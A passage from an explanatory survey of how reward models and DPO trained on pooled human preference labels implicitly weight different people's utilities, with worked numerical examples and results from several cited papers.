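Besides annotators' choices, developers could collect signals of how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response time, since people often answer faster when their preference is stronger. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data. Because some people generally answer faster than others, it compares response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one annotator. It can therefore help show that Ann prefers A to B more strongly than she prefers C to D, but it isn't designed to show whether either preference is stronger than Bob's.

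Ratings of preference strength raise the same difficulty. Khorasani and colleagues convert annotators' ratings into margins, the amounts by which one reward should exceed another. They prove that known margins can determine a prompt's noise scale from the model's comparison scores, but only if the margins can't all be written as differences between fixed numbers assigned to the responses. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces all three margins, so the scale stays undetermined. If the margin for A over C is also 1, no such numbers exist, and the inconsistency determines the scale. Most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses, which is never enough to determine the scale.

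The theorem assumes the margins are known in units of reward, but annotators may use the same rating for preferences of very different strength. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) gives the example of a scale from 0 to 100 on which one person uses only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. The paper adds that z-scoring, which subtracts each person's average and divides by their standard deviation, does not necessarily solve the problem.

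### Rescaling utilities and weights

Even a perfect measurement of the reward would not determine the units of utility. As in Harsanyi's sum, an auditor can multiply u_i by any positive number and divide w_i by the same number without changing any reward gap, choice or policy.

In the earlier two-group example, group 2 valued responses A, B and C at 0, 2 and 1.5, and the weights were 0.6 and 0.4. Doubling group 2's utilities to 0, 4 and 3 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.2, or 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to sum to 1. Halving them gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8, or about 0.43 and 0.57 when rescaled. The trained policy is the same in all three cases. An auditor could also report equal weights by multiplying group 1's utilities by 0.6 and group 2's by 0.4, then giving both groups a weight of 1.

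We could not decide between these descriptions by measuring each group's preferences better. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, note that two people's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that a difference is twice as great for one as for the other. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem as an unweighted sum, and notes that this sum is correct only if one chooses each person's utility function appropriately. Another set of utility functions that represented each person's preferences just as accurately would generally give a different ranking. The weighted and unweighted versions of the theorem therefore describe the same social preferences in different units.

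Some findings do not change when a group's utilities are rescaled. A weight of zero stays at zero and a negative weight stays negative, so an auditor with accurate utilities could still discover that a group's welfare doesn't count towards the reward or counts against it. The proportional change in relative weight between two models also stays the same. Suppose an older version of the model had weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and the new one has 0.6 and 0.4. Group 2's weight relative to group 1's has fallen from 1 to 0.67. If group 2's utilities are doubled, it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33, again a drop of a third. A developer can therefore say that an update reduced a group's relative weight without deciding how to compare the groups' utilities, as long as it uses the same utility numbers for both versions.

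### Normalisation as an ethical choice

A fixed rule for putting everyone's utilities on a common scale produces definite weights, but the weights depend on the rule. Three possible rules are to give everyone the same range of utility, the same variance or the same amount of choice noise. Under the first two rules, the weights also depend on which responses the auditor includes.

Adding a response D to the two-group example shows how much this matters. D is worth 0 to group 1 and −2 to group 2. Both groups prefer A and C to D, and the trained policy would almost never produce it. The table shows the weights, rescaled to add up to 1, that different rules give for the same reward. The last row assumes that group 2's choices are twice as noisy as group 1's.

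| Rule for the unit of utility | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range over A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Equal range over A, B, C and D | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Equal variance, with A, B and C equally likely | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Equal variance, with A, B, C and D equally likely | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Equal variance, with A, B and C as likely as under the trained policy | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Equal noise | 0.43 | 0.57 |

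Adding a response that nobody would choose makes group 2 appear to be the favoured group. Economists know this weakness of the equal-range rule, and they call summing utilities under that rule relative utilitarianism. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that adding or removing dominated alternatives, such as D, can affect its results. A language model has a practically unlimited set of possible responses, so the auditor has to decide how bad a response to include. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states more generally that any normalisation that satisfies the Pareto condition and is independent of irrelevant alternatives makes one party a dictator.

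The usual arguments for the equal-range rule concern fair influence. One, according to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), is that the rule stops people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. That is a good reason to use the rule in a vote, but the rule also gives someone who slightly prefers a friendlier tone the same range as someone who needs correct advice about a dangerous drug. An auditor who applies it would therefore remove that difference before checking whether training took it into account.

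MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour equal variance because they think it most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains the supporting result that, under strong assumptions of ignorance about what others want, equal variance makes each person equally likely to change which option comes out best. The same paper objects that the rule can leave one party expecting to lose from a compromise, and holds that a compromise should benefit everyone. Whether equal influence or mutual benefit matters more is a question of fairness, which measuring the reward cannot answer. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes work with the same three philosophers to find a principled rule of this kind, and reports that it "in a certain sense" failed.

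The equal-noise rule more plausibly measures something about people's experience. It resembles the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive as a unit. Ng uses this idea in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* to defend comparisons between people. But Edgeworth's unit depends on what a person can feel, whereas noise in preference labels also comes from haste and unclear instructions. Even without those sources of noise, the rule would give more weight to people who notice finer differences, which one might reasonably reject.

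A unit can also come from outside people's preferences. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start from people who all value one good at a constant rate, so a utility difference of t is worth t extra units of that good to everyone. They extend this to more abstract "virtual" goods, and call a set of utilities comparable if they all share such a unit. For chatbot responses, an auditor could use time as the good, asking people how many extra minutes they would wait to receive A instead of B and expressing every utility in minutes.

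This would make the weights precise, but someone would still have to argue that a minute should count the same for a night-shift nurse as for a retired person. Caradonna and Raines show that several common units are often available, that the resulting utilitarian rankings generally differ, and that choosing between them takes further economic or normative considerations. They don't claim that comparable utilities match what people feel. For expected-utility preferences, the sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule (which adds up the logarithms of utilities) all count as comparable and differ only in the unit. Choosing money as the unit is no easier than choosing time. Caradonna and Raines recall that the economist Paul Samuelson called it a "perversion" to add up people's utilities measured in money.

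Comparing utilities between people may still be possible. Harsanyi argues that economists have greatly exaggerated the difficulty for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, and that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. An auditor can also report results for a range of plausible units. In the two-group example, someone who thinks group 2's utilities might be too large or too small by a factor of 2 would put group 1's weight between 0.43 and 0.75, and could not say which group training favoured. If good evidence narrowed the possible error to a factor of 1.25, the range would be 0.55 to 0.65, and group 1 would have the larger weight throughout.

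## How pooled choices weight different people

A single reward fitted to many people's anonymous choices generally differs from the average of their utilities. This is true even if the auditor has settled the question of units by measuring everyone's utility in choice noise, and the developer has unlimited choices and fits them as closely as one reward allows. The reward gives strong preferences too little weight relative to mild ones, by an amount that depends on which responses people compared. There may therefore be no fixed set of welfare weights for the auditor to find.

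### A mild majority and a strongly opposed minority

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, examine a population with two types of people and two responses, A and B. A gives each member of the majority 1 more unit of utility than B, and each member of the minority M fewer. For any M of at least 3, they find population shares at which the fitted reward is higher for A even though mean utility is higher for B.

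With a majority of 70% and an M of 4, for example, the mean gain from A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. Members of the majority choose A 73.1% of the time, and members of the minority 1.8% of the time. If the developer puts each comparison to a random person, the share of choices for A is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

Training converges when the predicted share equals the observed share, at a reward gap of log(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07. The gap is positive, so the trained policy produces A more often than the reference policy did.

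An auditor who knows the utilities can solve for the weights. If the weights add up to 1, then w − 4(1 − w) = 0.07, which gives the majority a weight of 0.81 and the minority 0.19. If everyone counted equally, the weights would match the population shares, 0.70 and 0.30. Each member of the minority therefore counts for a little over half as much as each member of the majority.

The discount arises because someone who strongly dislikes A can do no more than choose B every time. If each minority member's loss from A were 100 instead of 4, the share of choices for A would fall only from 51.7% to 51.2%. The mean gain from A would drop to −29.3, but the fitted gap would still be positive, at 0.05. The weights that reproduce this gap are 0.99 for the majority and 0.01 for the minority.

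*Distributional Preference Learning* describes a hypothetical company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

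An auditor who found weights of 0.81 and 0.19 could not conclude that the developer had favoured the majority, since the logistic loss produced them without anyone choosing them. Nor would the same weights hold for other prompts. Suppose that on a second prompt, the majority gains 0.1 from one response and the minority loses 0.4. People choose that response 48.8% of the time, so the fitted gap is about −0.05, almost exactly the mean utility. The two prompts together give the equations

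w₁ − 4w₂ = 0.07

0.1w₁ − 0.4w₂ = −0.05.

The left side of the second equation is a tenth of the left side of the first, but the right sides have opposite signs, so no weights satisfy both. The premise that the reward is a weighted sum of utilities is false here, even though each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The choices do not reveal this, because one reward fits both prompts perfectly.

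### The discount on firm preferences

Aouad and colleagues derive a general formula for the discount when people care about several features of a response. Person i has a list of feature weights θ_i, and d is the list of differences in features between two responses. The person's utility gap is then θ_i·d, the sum of each weight times its difference. The formula (their Proposition 1) assumes that everyone's utility is linear in the same features, that everyone has the same noise scale, that a randomly chosen person answers each comparison, and that the feature differences are normally distributed around zero.

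When training has settled, the fitted feature weights θ̂ satisfy

E[σ(θ̂·d) d] = E[σ(θ_i·d) d],

where the average on the right is over people as well as pairs. In words, the predicted choices must match the real ones on average, when one multiplies each by the feature differences. For a normal distribution, a result called Stein's lemma states that

E[σ(θ·d) d] = E[σ′(θ·d)] Σθ,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling Σ shows that θ̂ is proportional to the average of v_i θ_i over people, with

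v_i = E[σ′(θ_i·d)].

The slope σ′ equals σ(1 − σ), which is also the variance of a choice between two options. It is 0.25 for someone who picks each response half the time, 0.20 for someone who picks one response 73% of the time, and 0.05 for someone who picks one 95% of the time. The factor v_i is therefore the average variance of person i's choices, so people who choose more consistently get less weight.

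Aouad and colleagues give a set of numbers that we can read as weights on accuracy and friendliness. Half the population puts 2 on accuracy and −1 on friendliness, and the other half puts 0 on accuracy and 1 on friendliness. The average person puts 1 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If the feature differences are independent with a variance of 1, v_i is 0.141 for the first half and 0.207 for the second, so the fitted weights are proportional to

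0.141 × (2, −1) + 0.207 × (0, 1) = (0.282, 0.066).

The fitted reward weights friendliness about 0.23 times as much as accuracy. The two halves have the same number of people, but the first has a weight of only 0.41.

The next table shows how the discount grows with preference strength, measured as the standard deviation of a person's utility gaps across the compared pairs. The last column gives the person's total influence on the fitted reward, which is their weight times their preference strength.

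| Strength of preferences | Weight v_i | Weight × strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |

Someone whose preferences are ten times as strong as another person's has only about 1.9 times the pull. Under the assumption of normal feature differences made by Aouad and colleagues, the weight per unit of utility falls to zero as preferences strengthen, but the pull levels off at about 0.40. People with the firmest preferences therefore still influence the direction of the reward, and Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that they are ignored in the limit is too strong. The minority in the two-type case also keeps its influence. However much it dislikes A, its choices lower the fitted gap from 1, the value for the majority alone, to about 0.05.

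This limit on influence gives people a reason to exaggerate. If every member of the majority in the two-type case chose A every time instead of 73% of the time, the share of choices for A would rise from 51.7% to 70.5%, and the fitted gap from 0.07 to 0.87. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under their linear model, anyone who contributes labels can gain by answering as if their preferences were stronger. They also prove that this incentive disappears once everyone answers with complete consistency. Each label is then a vote, and the strength of a preference no longer affects the choices.

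The discount is unfair only if people choose more consistently because they have more at stake. Aouad and colleagues ensure this by assuming that everyone has the same noise scale. If members of the minority instead chose B so reliably because they were careful, and each lost only 1 from A, the labels would be the same. The mean gain from A would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the fitted reward would correctly rank A above B.

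The same formula affects feature weights when a developer merges labels made under different instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators compared responses for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in another. Suppose that half of the labels come from each part, and that annotators apply the harmlessness criterion with a strength of 4 and the helpfulness criterion with a strength of 1. The average would put four times as much weight on harmlessness as on helpfulness, but by the figures in the table, the fitted reward puts only about 1.8 times as much. An auditor who took this ratio as the developer's chosen trade-off would be mistaken, because the ratio depends on how consistently annotators applied each criterion.

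Real feature differences are unlikely to follow a normal distribution exactly, so these figures are illustrations. The two-type case shows that the discount itself does not depend on normality.

### Ranking by total wins

When people compare many responses to the same prompt, the fitted reward has another simple property. Suppose the developer has people compare every pair of responses equally often, and let p(a, b) be the share of people who choose a over b. A small change in the reward r_a of response a changes the total loss in proportion to the sum of σ(r_a − r_b) − p(a, b) over all other responses b. At the minimum this sum is zero, so

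Σ σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ p(a, b).

The left side is the total number of wins the fitted reward predicts for a, and the right side is the actual total, counting a 60% share as 0.6 of a win. If a has a higher reward than c, its predicted share is higher than c's against every other response and in their comparison with each other. The response with the higher reward must therefore have more wins.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves this result and so equates pooled preference learning with a Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data and uniformly random pairs. It also assumes that the reward of each response can take any value, which is not true for a network that has to generalise across prompts.

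Ranking by total wins can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses according to their ranking. A has 1.2 wins, B has 1.4 and C has 0.4, so B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Solving the equations puts B's reward 0.31 above A's and 1.55 above C's.

| Comparison | Actual share for the first response | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
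|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair but give the right number of wins for each response. B might well be the best choice, because the 40% who prefer it rank A last and could be much worse off with A. But people would also give these rankings if A were much better for the 60% and only trivially worse for the rest, in which case B has the lower mean utility. The reward of 0.31 in B's favour comes from how people rank the responses, and an auditor cannot interpret it as an amount of welfare.

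The gap between A and B also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the developer removed C from the data, the fitted reward would put A above B by 0.41. The welfare weights that an auditor calculated from this gap would change too, though nobody's preferences had. (Identity preference optimisation uses a related win rate, but builds it directly into the objective.)

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

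Developers rarely have people compare every pair equally often. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe the fitted reward without assuming equal comparison counts. They show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted choice shares, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often people compared it. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual choices by this weighted average (a projection), and accuracy counts most on the pairs people compared most often.

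In the example with A, B and C, this makes the winner depend on which pairs the developer chooses. If people compare A with B twice as often as they make each of the other comparisons, the fitted rewards of A and B are equal. If they compare A with B more often than that, A has the higher reward, and at four times as often as each of the others, A's reward is 0.19 above B's. The developer could therefore change whether the 60% or the 40% appears to be favoured by collecting more comparisons of one pair from the same people, even though their preferences stay the same.

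The projection is exact when the choices already follow a Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues' condition for this requires the odds of choosing one response over another to equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response. The odds must therefore multiply, so if people choose A over B with odds of 2 to 1 and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, they must choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1. The earlier example breaks this rule, because everyone chooses B over C but the odds of A over C are only 1.5 to 1. An auditor with enough repeated comparisons could use the rule to check whether one Bradley–Terry reward explains the choices.

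Data can pass the check even when people disagree. The two-type population passes automatically because, with only two responses, there is nothing to multiply. Pukdee and colleagues also describe data that pass by design, in which the preferred responses are drawn from a "good" generator and the rejected ones from a "bad" generator, independently for each prompt. The fitted reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. The pairs of large-model and small-model responses used for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 have roughly this form. A reward fitted perfectly to such data measures how much more often the larger model would give a response than the smaller one would, and it need not be a sum of anyone's utilities.

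### Populations that anonymous choices cannot distinguish

The two-type population chooses A 51.7% of the time, as does a uniform population in which everyone gains 0.07 from A. Even with unlimited data, a developer could not tell the two populations apart from anonymous records. Yet A has the higher mean utility in the uniform population, while B has the higher mean utility in the two-type population. No training method that uses only these records can pick the better response in both cases, because the data are the same.

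Aouad and colleagues report that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, found that no method can recover mean utility from such data for every possible population. Methods can still limit distortion, which compares the highest achievable average utility with the average utility under the trained model. According to Aouad and colleagues, the best known methods keep distortion within a constant factor even in the worst case. Such a guarantee limits the population's total welfare loss, but it does not determine who loses welfare, and an auditor could not use it to find anyone's weight.

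*Distributional Preference Learning* shows that if people reported their utilities as numbers instead of choosing between options, a least-squares regression on the pooled reports would recover the mean utility, even without knowing who reported what. In the two-type case, 70% of people would report 1 and 30% would report −4, for a mean of −0.5. But this only works if everyone uses the rating scale in the same way.

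The other options are to make assumptions about how people's preferences are distributed, or to record who made each choice.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a sign estimator for the case of symmetric disagreement. It picks the reward that agrees with as many labels as possible about which response is better. A label counts as an error if the chosen response doesn't have the higher reward, and all errors count equally, however large the gap between the two rewards.

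Symmetry means that deviations above and below the population's mean utility are equally common. If the mean utility gap between A and B is zero, then for every person with a gap of 3 there is another with a gap of −3. The first chooses A 95% of the time and the second 5%, so A's overall share is 50%. If the mean gap is above zero, everyone's gap shifts upwards and A's share rises above 50%. Under symmetry, the response that wins most of the labels therefore always has the higher mean utility.

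The population that disagrees about accuracy and friendliness is symmetric because its two halves lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the average. Suppose a response is 0.2 points less accurate than another and 2 points friendlier. Its mean utility is 0.2 lower, but the ordinary fit ranks it higher because −0.2 + 0.23 × 2 is positive. The first half chooses it 8% of the time and the second half 88%, so its overall share is 48%. The sign estimator uses only the fact that this share is below 50%, and correctly ranks the response lower.

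Economists often make a similar assumption. A standard model gives people's preferences a normal distribution, which is symmetric. But the two-type population is not symmetric, because the majority lies 1.5 above the mean and the minority 3.5 below. A wins 51.7% of the labels there, so the sign estimator also favours A. The estimator therefore fails in the case Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem, and it would probably fail for the students who need the Pell Grant. An auditor concerned about small groups with a lot at stake has particular reason to doubt that disagreement is symmetric.

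For general utilities, the sign estimator recovers only a ranking of responses by mean utility. If utilities are linear and the comparisons are varied enough, it also recovers the ratios between the average feature weights, such as how much accuracy the average person would give up for friendliness. It does not recover the size of any reward gap in units of choice noise, or estimate how an existing model weighted people. Where its assumptions hold, it trains a reward that counts all labellers equally, or in proportion to their labels if some supply more than others. A group that supplied 2% of the labels would get 2% of the weight in the average, whatever its share of the population.

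This robustness to strong preferences requires more data and computation. The guaranteed error falls with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels. Finding the reward with the fewest errors is also computationally intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues approximate the error count with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. They avoid the usual substitute, a convex loss, because the logistic loss is convex and would make the result sensitive to strong preferences again.

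The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, or "digital twins", selected from profiles that other researchers had built from interviews of about 500 questions each. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response over another. The 43,834 pairs of responses came from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers used the estimated probabilities to fit a utility function with 2,880 features for each twin, and treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth. They then drew anonymous choices and fitted rewards to them.

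The ordinary fit's feature weights were 63° away from the true average, and the sign estimator's were 41° away. Two unrelated lists of this length would be about 90° apart. The ordinary fit ranked the two responses differently from the true average in about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator did so in about 8%. When the researchers increased the variance between personas twelvefold, the rates rose to 18% and 11%. These personas were not required to be symmetric, which suggests that the method can still work when its symmetry assumption doesn't hold exactly. But a single language model played all 200 personas, and on a typical question two personas' choice probabilities differed by only about 10 percentage points, which may be less than real people differ.

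The angles matter more than the disagreement rates for reading feature weights off a reward. A reward can rank 88% of pairs correctly while its feature weights point 63° away from the correct direction. Some of that error may come from the limited number of labels rather than from pooling, but a developer who checked only the rankings would miss it either way.

### Recording who made each choice

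A developer who records which person made each choice can distinguish populations that look the same in anonymous data. Suppose the developer asks each person to compare A and B twice, and the noise in their two answers is independent. About 50% of people in the uniform population give the same answer both times, compared with about 71% in the two-type population, where most members of the minority choose B twice. With more comparisons per person, the developer could estimate each person's utilities and average them with any weights.

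A few labels per person may not be enough. Aouad and colleagues also tried sorting people into groups with similar preferences and fitting a reward to each group, using five labels from each simulated participant. Two groups gave better results than a single pooled reward, but results got worse with three and five. The sign estimator did better than all of these without using information about who made each choice.

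Wojtowicz and colleagues explain how pooled training affects welfare when it ignores who gave each label. They measure each person's welfare by the utility they get from the model's choices between pairs of responses, compared with choosing at random. If the training questions have the same distribution as the questions in use, the fitted model gives each person the same expected welfare as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery picks a person at random from those who labelled it and does what that person would choose. In this lottery, a group that supplies 2% of the labels on every question decides 2% of the questions. Its share of the labels works like a share of the votes rather than a welfare weight, which would multiply what the group stands to gain or lose.

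The developer can correct for this if it knows who supplied each label and can weight labels differently. In the two-type case, a reward gap of −0.5 corresponds to choosing A 37.8% of the time. The developer can get that figure by giving the majority's labels 50.4% of the total weight instead of 70%, since 0.504 × 0.731 + 0.496 × 0.018 = 0.378. Each minority member's label then counts about 2.3 times as much as each majority member's. On the earlier prompt with smaller stakes, the majority's labels need 69.7% of the weight, which is almost its share of the population.

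Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the general result for linear utilities. With separate label weights for every person and question, training can reach a welfare-weighted average of utilities for any welfare weights the developer chooses. If all labels count equally, at most one reward can match the pooled choices exactly, and it need not be the average the developer wants. The condition for reaching a reward is that its gap on every question lies between the smallest and largest individual gaps, and an average always meets this condition.

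These results give the label weights needed in training when the utilities are known and the welfare weights have been chosen. They do not recover welfare weights from a finished model. In the corrected two-type case, the resulting reward counts everyone's utility equally, although the minority, 30% of the people, has almost half of the total label weight. An auditor who saw only the label weights might think that the developer had given the minority extra influence. To see that the weighting is equal, the auditor would need the reward gap of −0.5 and the two groups' utilities. Individually labelled data can supply the utilities, in units of choice noise, and so help to recover welfare weights, whereas the sign estimator offers only rankings or the trade-offs of an average person.

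Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted a separate preference model to each participant in four datasets of real choices. The choices concern kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems from the Moral Machine project, and language model responses from Community Alignment. For each dataset, they compared the highest achievable total welfare, with participants weighted equally, to the total welfare from letting a random participant decide. The pooled fit approaches this random rule when everyone labels consistently and equally often.

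| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Accuracy on held-out choices | Welfare lost by the random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 45 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The loss was smallest where the majorities were largest. The researchers prove that a random rule can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in the worst case, but the losses in these experiments were well below that. The worst case requires a small group with a very strong preference opposed to a large group with a weak one, a pattern they did not find in the four datasets. The two-type case may therefore be more extreme than most real disagreements, at least among people who take part in such studies. The experiments show how different rules affect welfare, but they do not test whether reweighting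 individual labels works in practice.

In Community Alignment, some of the 2,387 annotators did worse under the pooled fit than if the model had chosen at random. This also happened under the rule that maximised total welfare with equal weights, just as equal weights could harm the dialect speakers in the earlier example. The researchers could prevent such losses by guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare, though this would lower the average somewhat. They prove that maximising welfare with such a guarantee is equivalent to maximising a sum with extra weight on the people it protects. An auditor who found extra weight on a group therefore could not tell whether the developer had valued the group's interests more highly or had only promised not to harm it.

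The amount of individually labelled data an auditor would need depends on the question. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how each participant's inclusion in training changed every other participant's welfare, then compared the estimates from two random halves of the data. The correlation was 0.90 for kidney allocation, where people had made hundreds of comparisons between patients described by five features. It was 0.39 for Community Alignment, the only one of the four datasets about language models, and 0.08 for Moral Machine.

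## Dependence on the reference policy and on β

An auditor of a released model may not know which reference policy or which β the developer used. Using the wrong β multiplies every reward gap by the same factor, so the ratios between welfare weights don't change. Using the wrong reference policy changes the gaps by different amounts, which can reverse a finding about which group counted for more.

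### Frequent responses and valued responses

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. The rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives A 77% of the time and B 23%, so someone judging only by the model's answers would think that training had favoured A. The log-ratios are log(0.768/0.9) = −0.16 for A and log(0.232/0.1) = 0.84 for B, and they differ by 1, which is the true difference in reward.

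Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%. The trained policy then favours B only if B's reward exceeds A's by more than β log 9, which is 2.2 when β is 1 and 0.22 when β is 0.1. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 in B's favour would give B a probability above 99.9%.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same pattern in two 7-billion-parameter models. They trained each with DPO on about 64,000 response pairs that GPT-4 had scored. On held-out pairs, they checked how often the better-scored response had the higher implicit reward, and how often it had the higher probability under the trained policy.

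| β | Mistral: implicit reward | Mistral: probability | Tülu 2: implicit reward | Tülu 2: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

At a β of 0.1, ranking responses by the policy's own probabilities was no more accurate than chance, although ranking them by the implicit reward was right about three-quarters of the time. Before training, the probabilities had given the right ranking only 44% of the time, and a strong penalty kept the policy close to that starting point. Developers can't remove the reference policy's influence by making β very small, because at 0.005 the Mistral model's answers got worse and the Tülu 2 model degenerated.

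DPO can also raise the probability of a response that the reference policy had not undervalued. If people choose B over A 73% of the time and the reference policy already produces B 73% of the time, DPO with a β of 1 still raises B to 88%. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, if DPO improves a policy on prompts where the reference policy was poor, it must also move the policy away from people's preferences on prompts where the reference policy already matched them.

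### The error from a wrong reference policy

Let π_wrong be the model that the auditor uses in place of the true reference policy. The auditor then calculates

β log(π(y|x)/π_wrong(y|x)) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log(π_ref(y|x)/π_wrong(y|x)).

The last term is the error for response y. The error in the reward gap between two responses is the difference between their errors, so an error that is the same for both cancels out.

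In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β was 0.5. An auditor who assumes a uniform reference policy gets these results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward with the true reference | 0.304 | −0.696 | −1.696 |
| Error | 0.203 | −0.053 | −0.255 |
| Implicit reward with a uniform reference | 0.507 | −0.749 | −1.951 |

The true gaps are both 1, but the auditor finds about 1.26 between A and B and 1.20 between B and C. Both estimates are too large because the reference policy already favoured A over B and B over C, and the auditor attributes that preference to people's choices.

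Larger errors can change who appears to be favoured. In the two-group example, the true reference policy gave A, B and C equal probabilities, β was 0.1, and the weights were 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2. Suppose the auditor's stand-in also gives B and C equal probabilities but makes A e⁵ times (about 148 times) as likely as either. The measured gap between A and B falls by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, from 0.4 to −0.1, while the gap between C and B stays at 0.4. Solving the same equations gives weights of 0.85 for group 1 and 0.90 for group 2. If A is 100 tokens long, an average difference of 0.05 in log-probability per token is enough to produce this factor of 148.

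Collecting more choices would not reduce the error, which depends only on β and the two reference models. A regression over many pairs would partly average out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose the true reference policy gives polite responses a log-probability 3 higher than the stand-in does, relative to otherwise similar responses. With a β of 0.1, the error then adds 0.3 to the estimated weight on politeness.

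*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. When Lambert and colleagues replaced the reference policy with a similar but different base model, the accuracy of DPO models fell to about the level of random guessing.

### An unknown β

If the auditor has the right reference policy but does not know β, they can set β to 1 and use the log-ratios alone. In the two-group example, both gaps are then 4 instead of 0.4. The weights are 6 and 4 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, but group 1's weight is still one and a half times group 2's.

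Guesses about β could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Liu, Liu and Cohan note that the developers of Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used 0.1, but found that their own Mistral model scored best on a test of instruction-following at 0.01. An auditor who guessed 0.1 for a model trained at 0.01 would report weights ten times too large, though the ratios between them would be correct.

The auditor needs β to say how consistently people chose. A log-ratio gap of 10 corresponds to a 73% choice rate if β is 0.1 and to a rate above 99% if β is 0.5. With a sample of choices like those used in training, the auditor could estimate β. If people choose the first response 73% of the time in pairs where its log-ratio is higher by 10, β is about 0.1, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds and training reached its optimum.

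A very large β can make the implicit reward hard to recover in practice. Hu and colleagues show that the policy that minimises the DPO loss approaches the reference policy as β grows. At a β of 100, a reward gap of 1 changes the log-ratio by only 0.01, and rounding in a model's published parameters could hide a change that small.

### Models trained in several stages

For the Mistral model above, the developers began with the base model, fine-tuned it on a dataset of conversations called UltraChat, and used the result as both the starting point and the reference for DPO. An auditor who has only the base and final models can calculate

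log(π_final/π_base) = log(π_final/π_SFT) + log(π_SFT/π_base),

where π_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning. Only the first term on the right comes from preference training. The second shows how the example answers changed the model.

The second term may have little to do with what people prefer. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on human-written answers from three sources and calculated the log-ratio of each resulting model to the original. In almost every held-out pair of one human answer and one answer from the original model, the human answer had the higher log-ratio, so the measure detected what the training had changed. But on three datasets of human preferences it agreed only weakly with people's choices, and among responses of similar length the agreement fell to chance or reversed.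 An auditor who used the base model as the reference could therefore mistake a change towards the style of the example answers for a preference.

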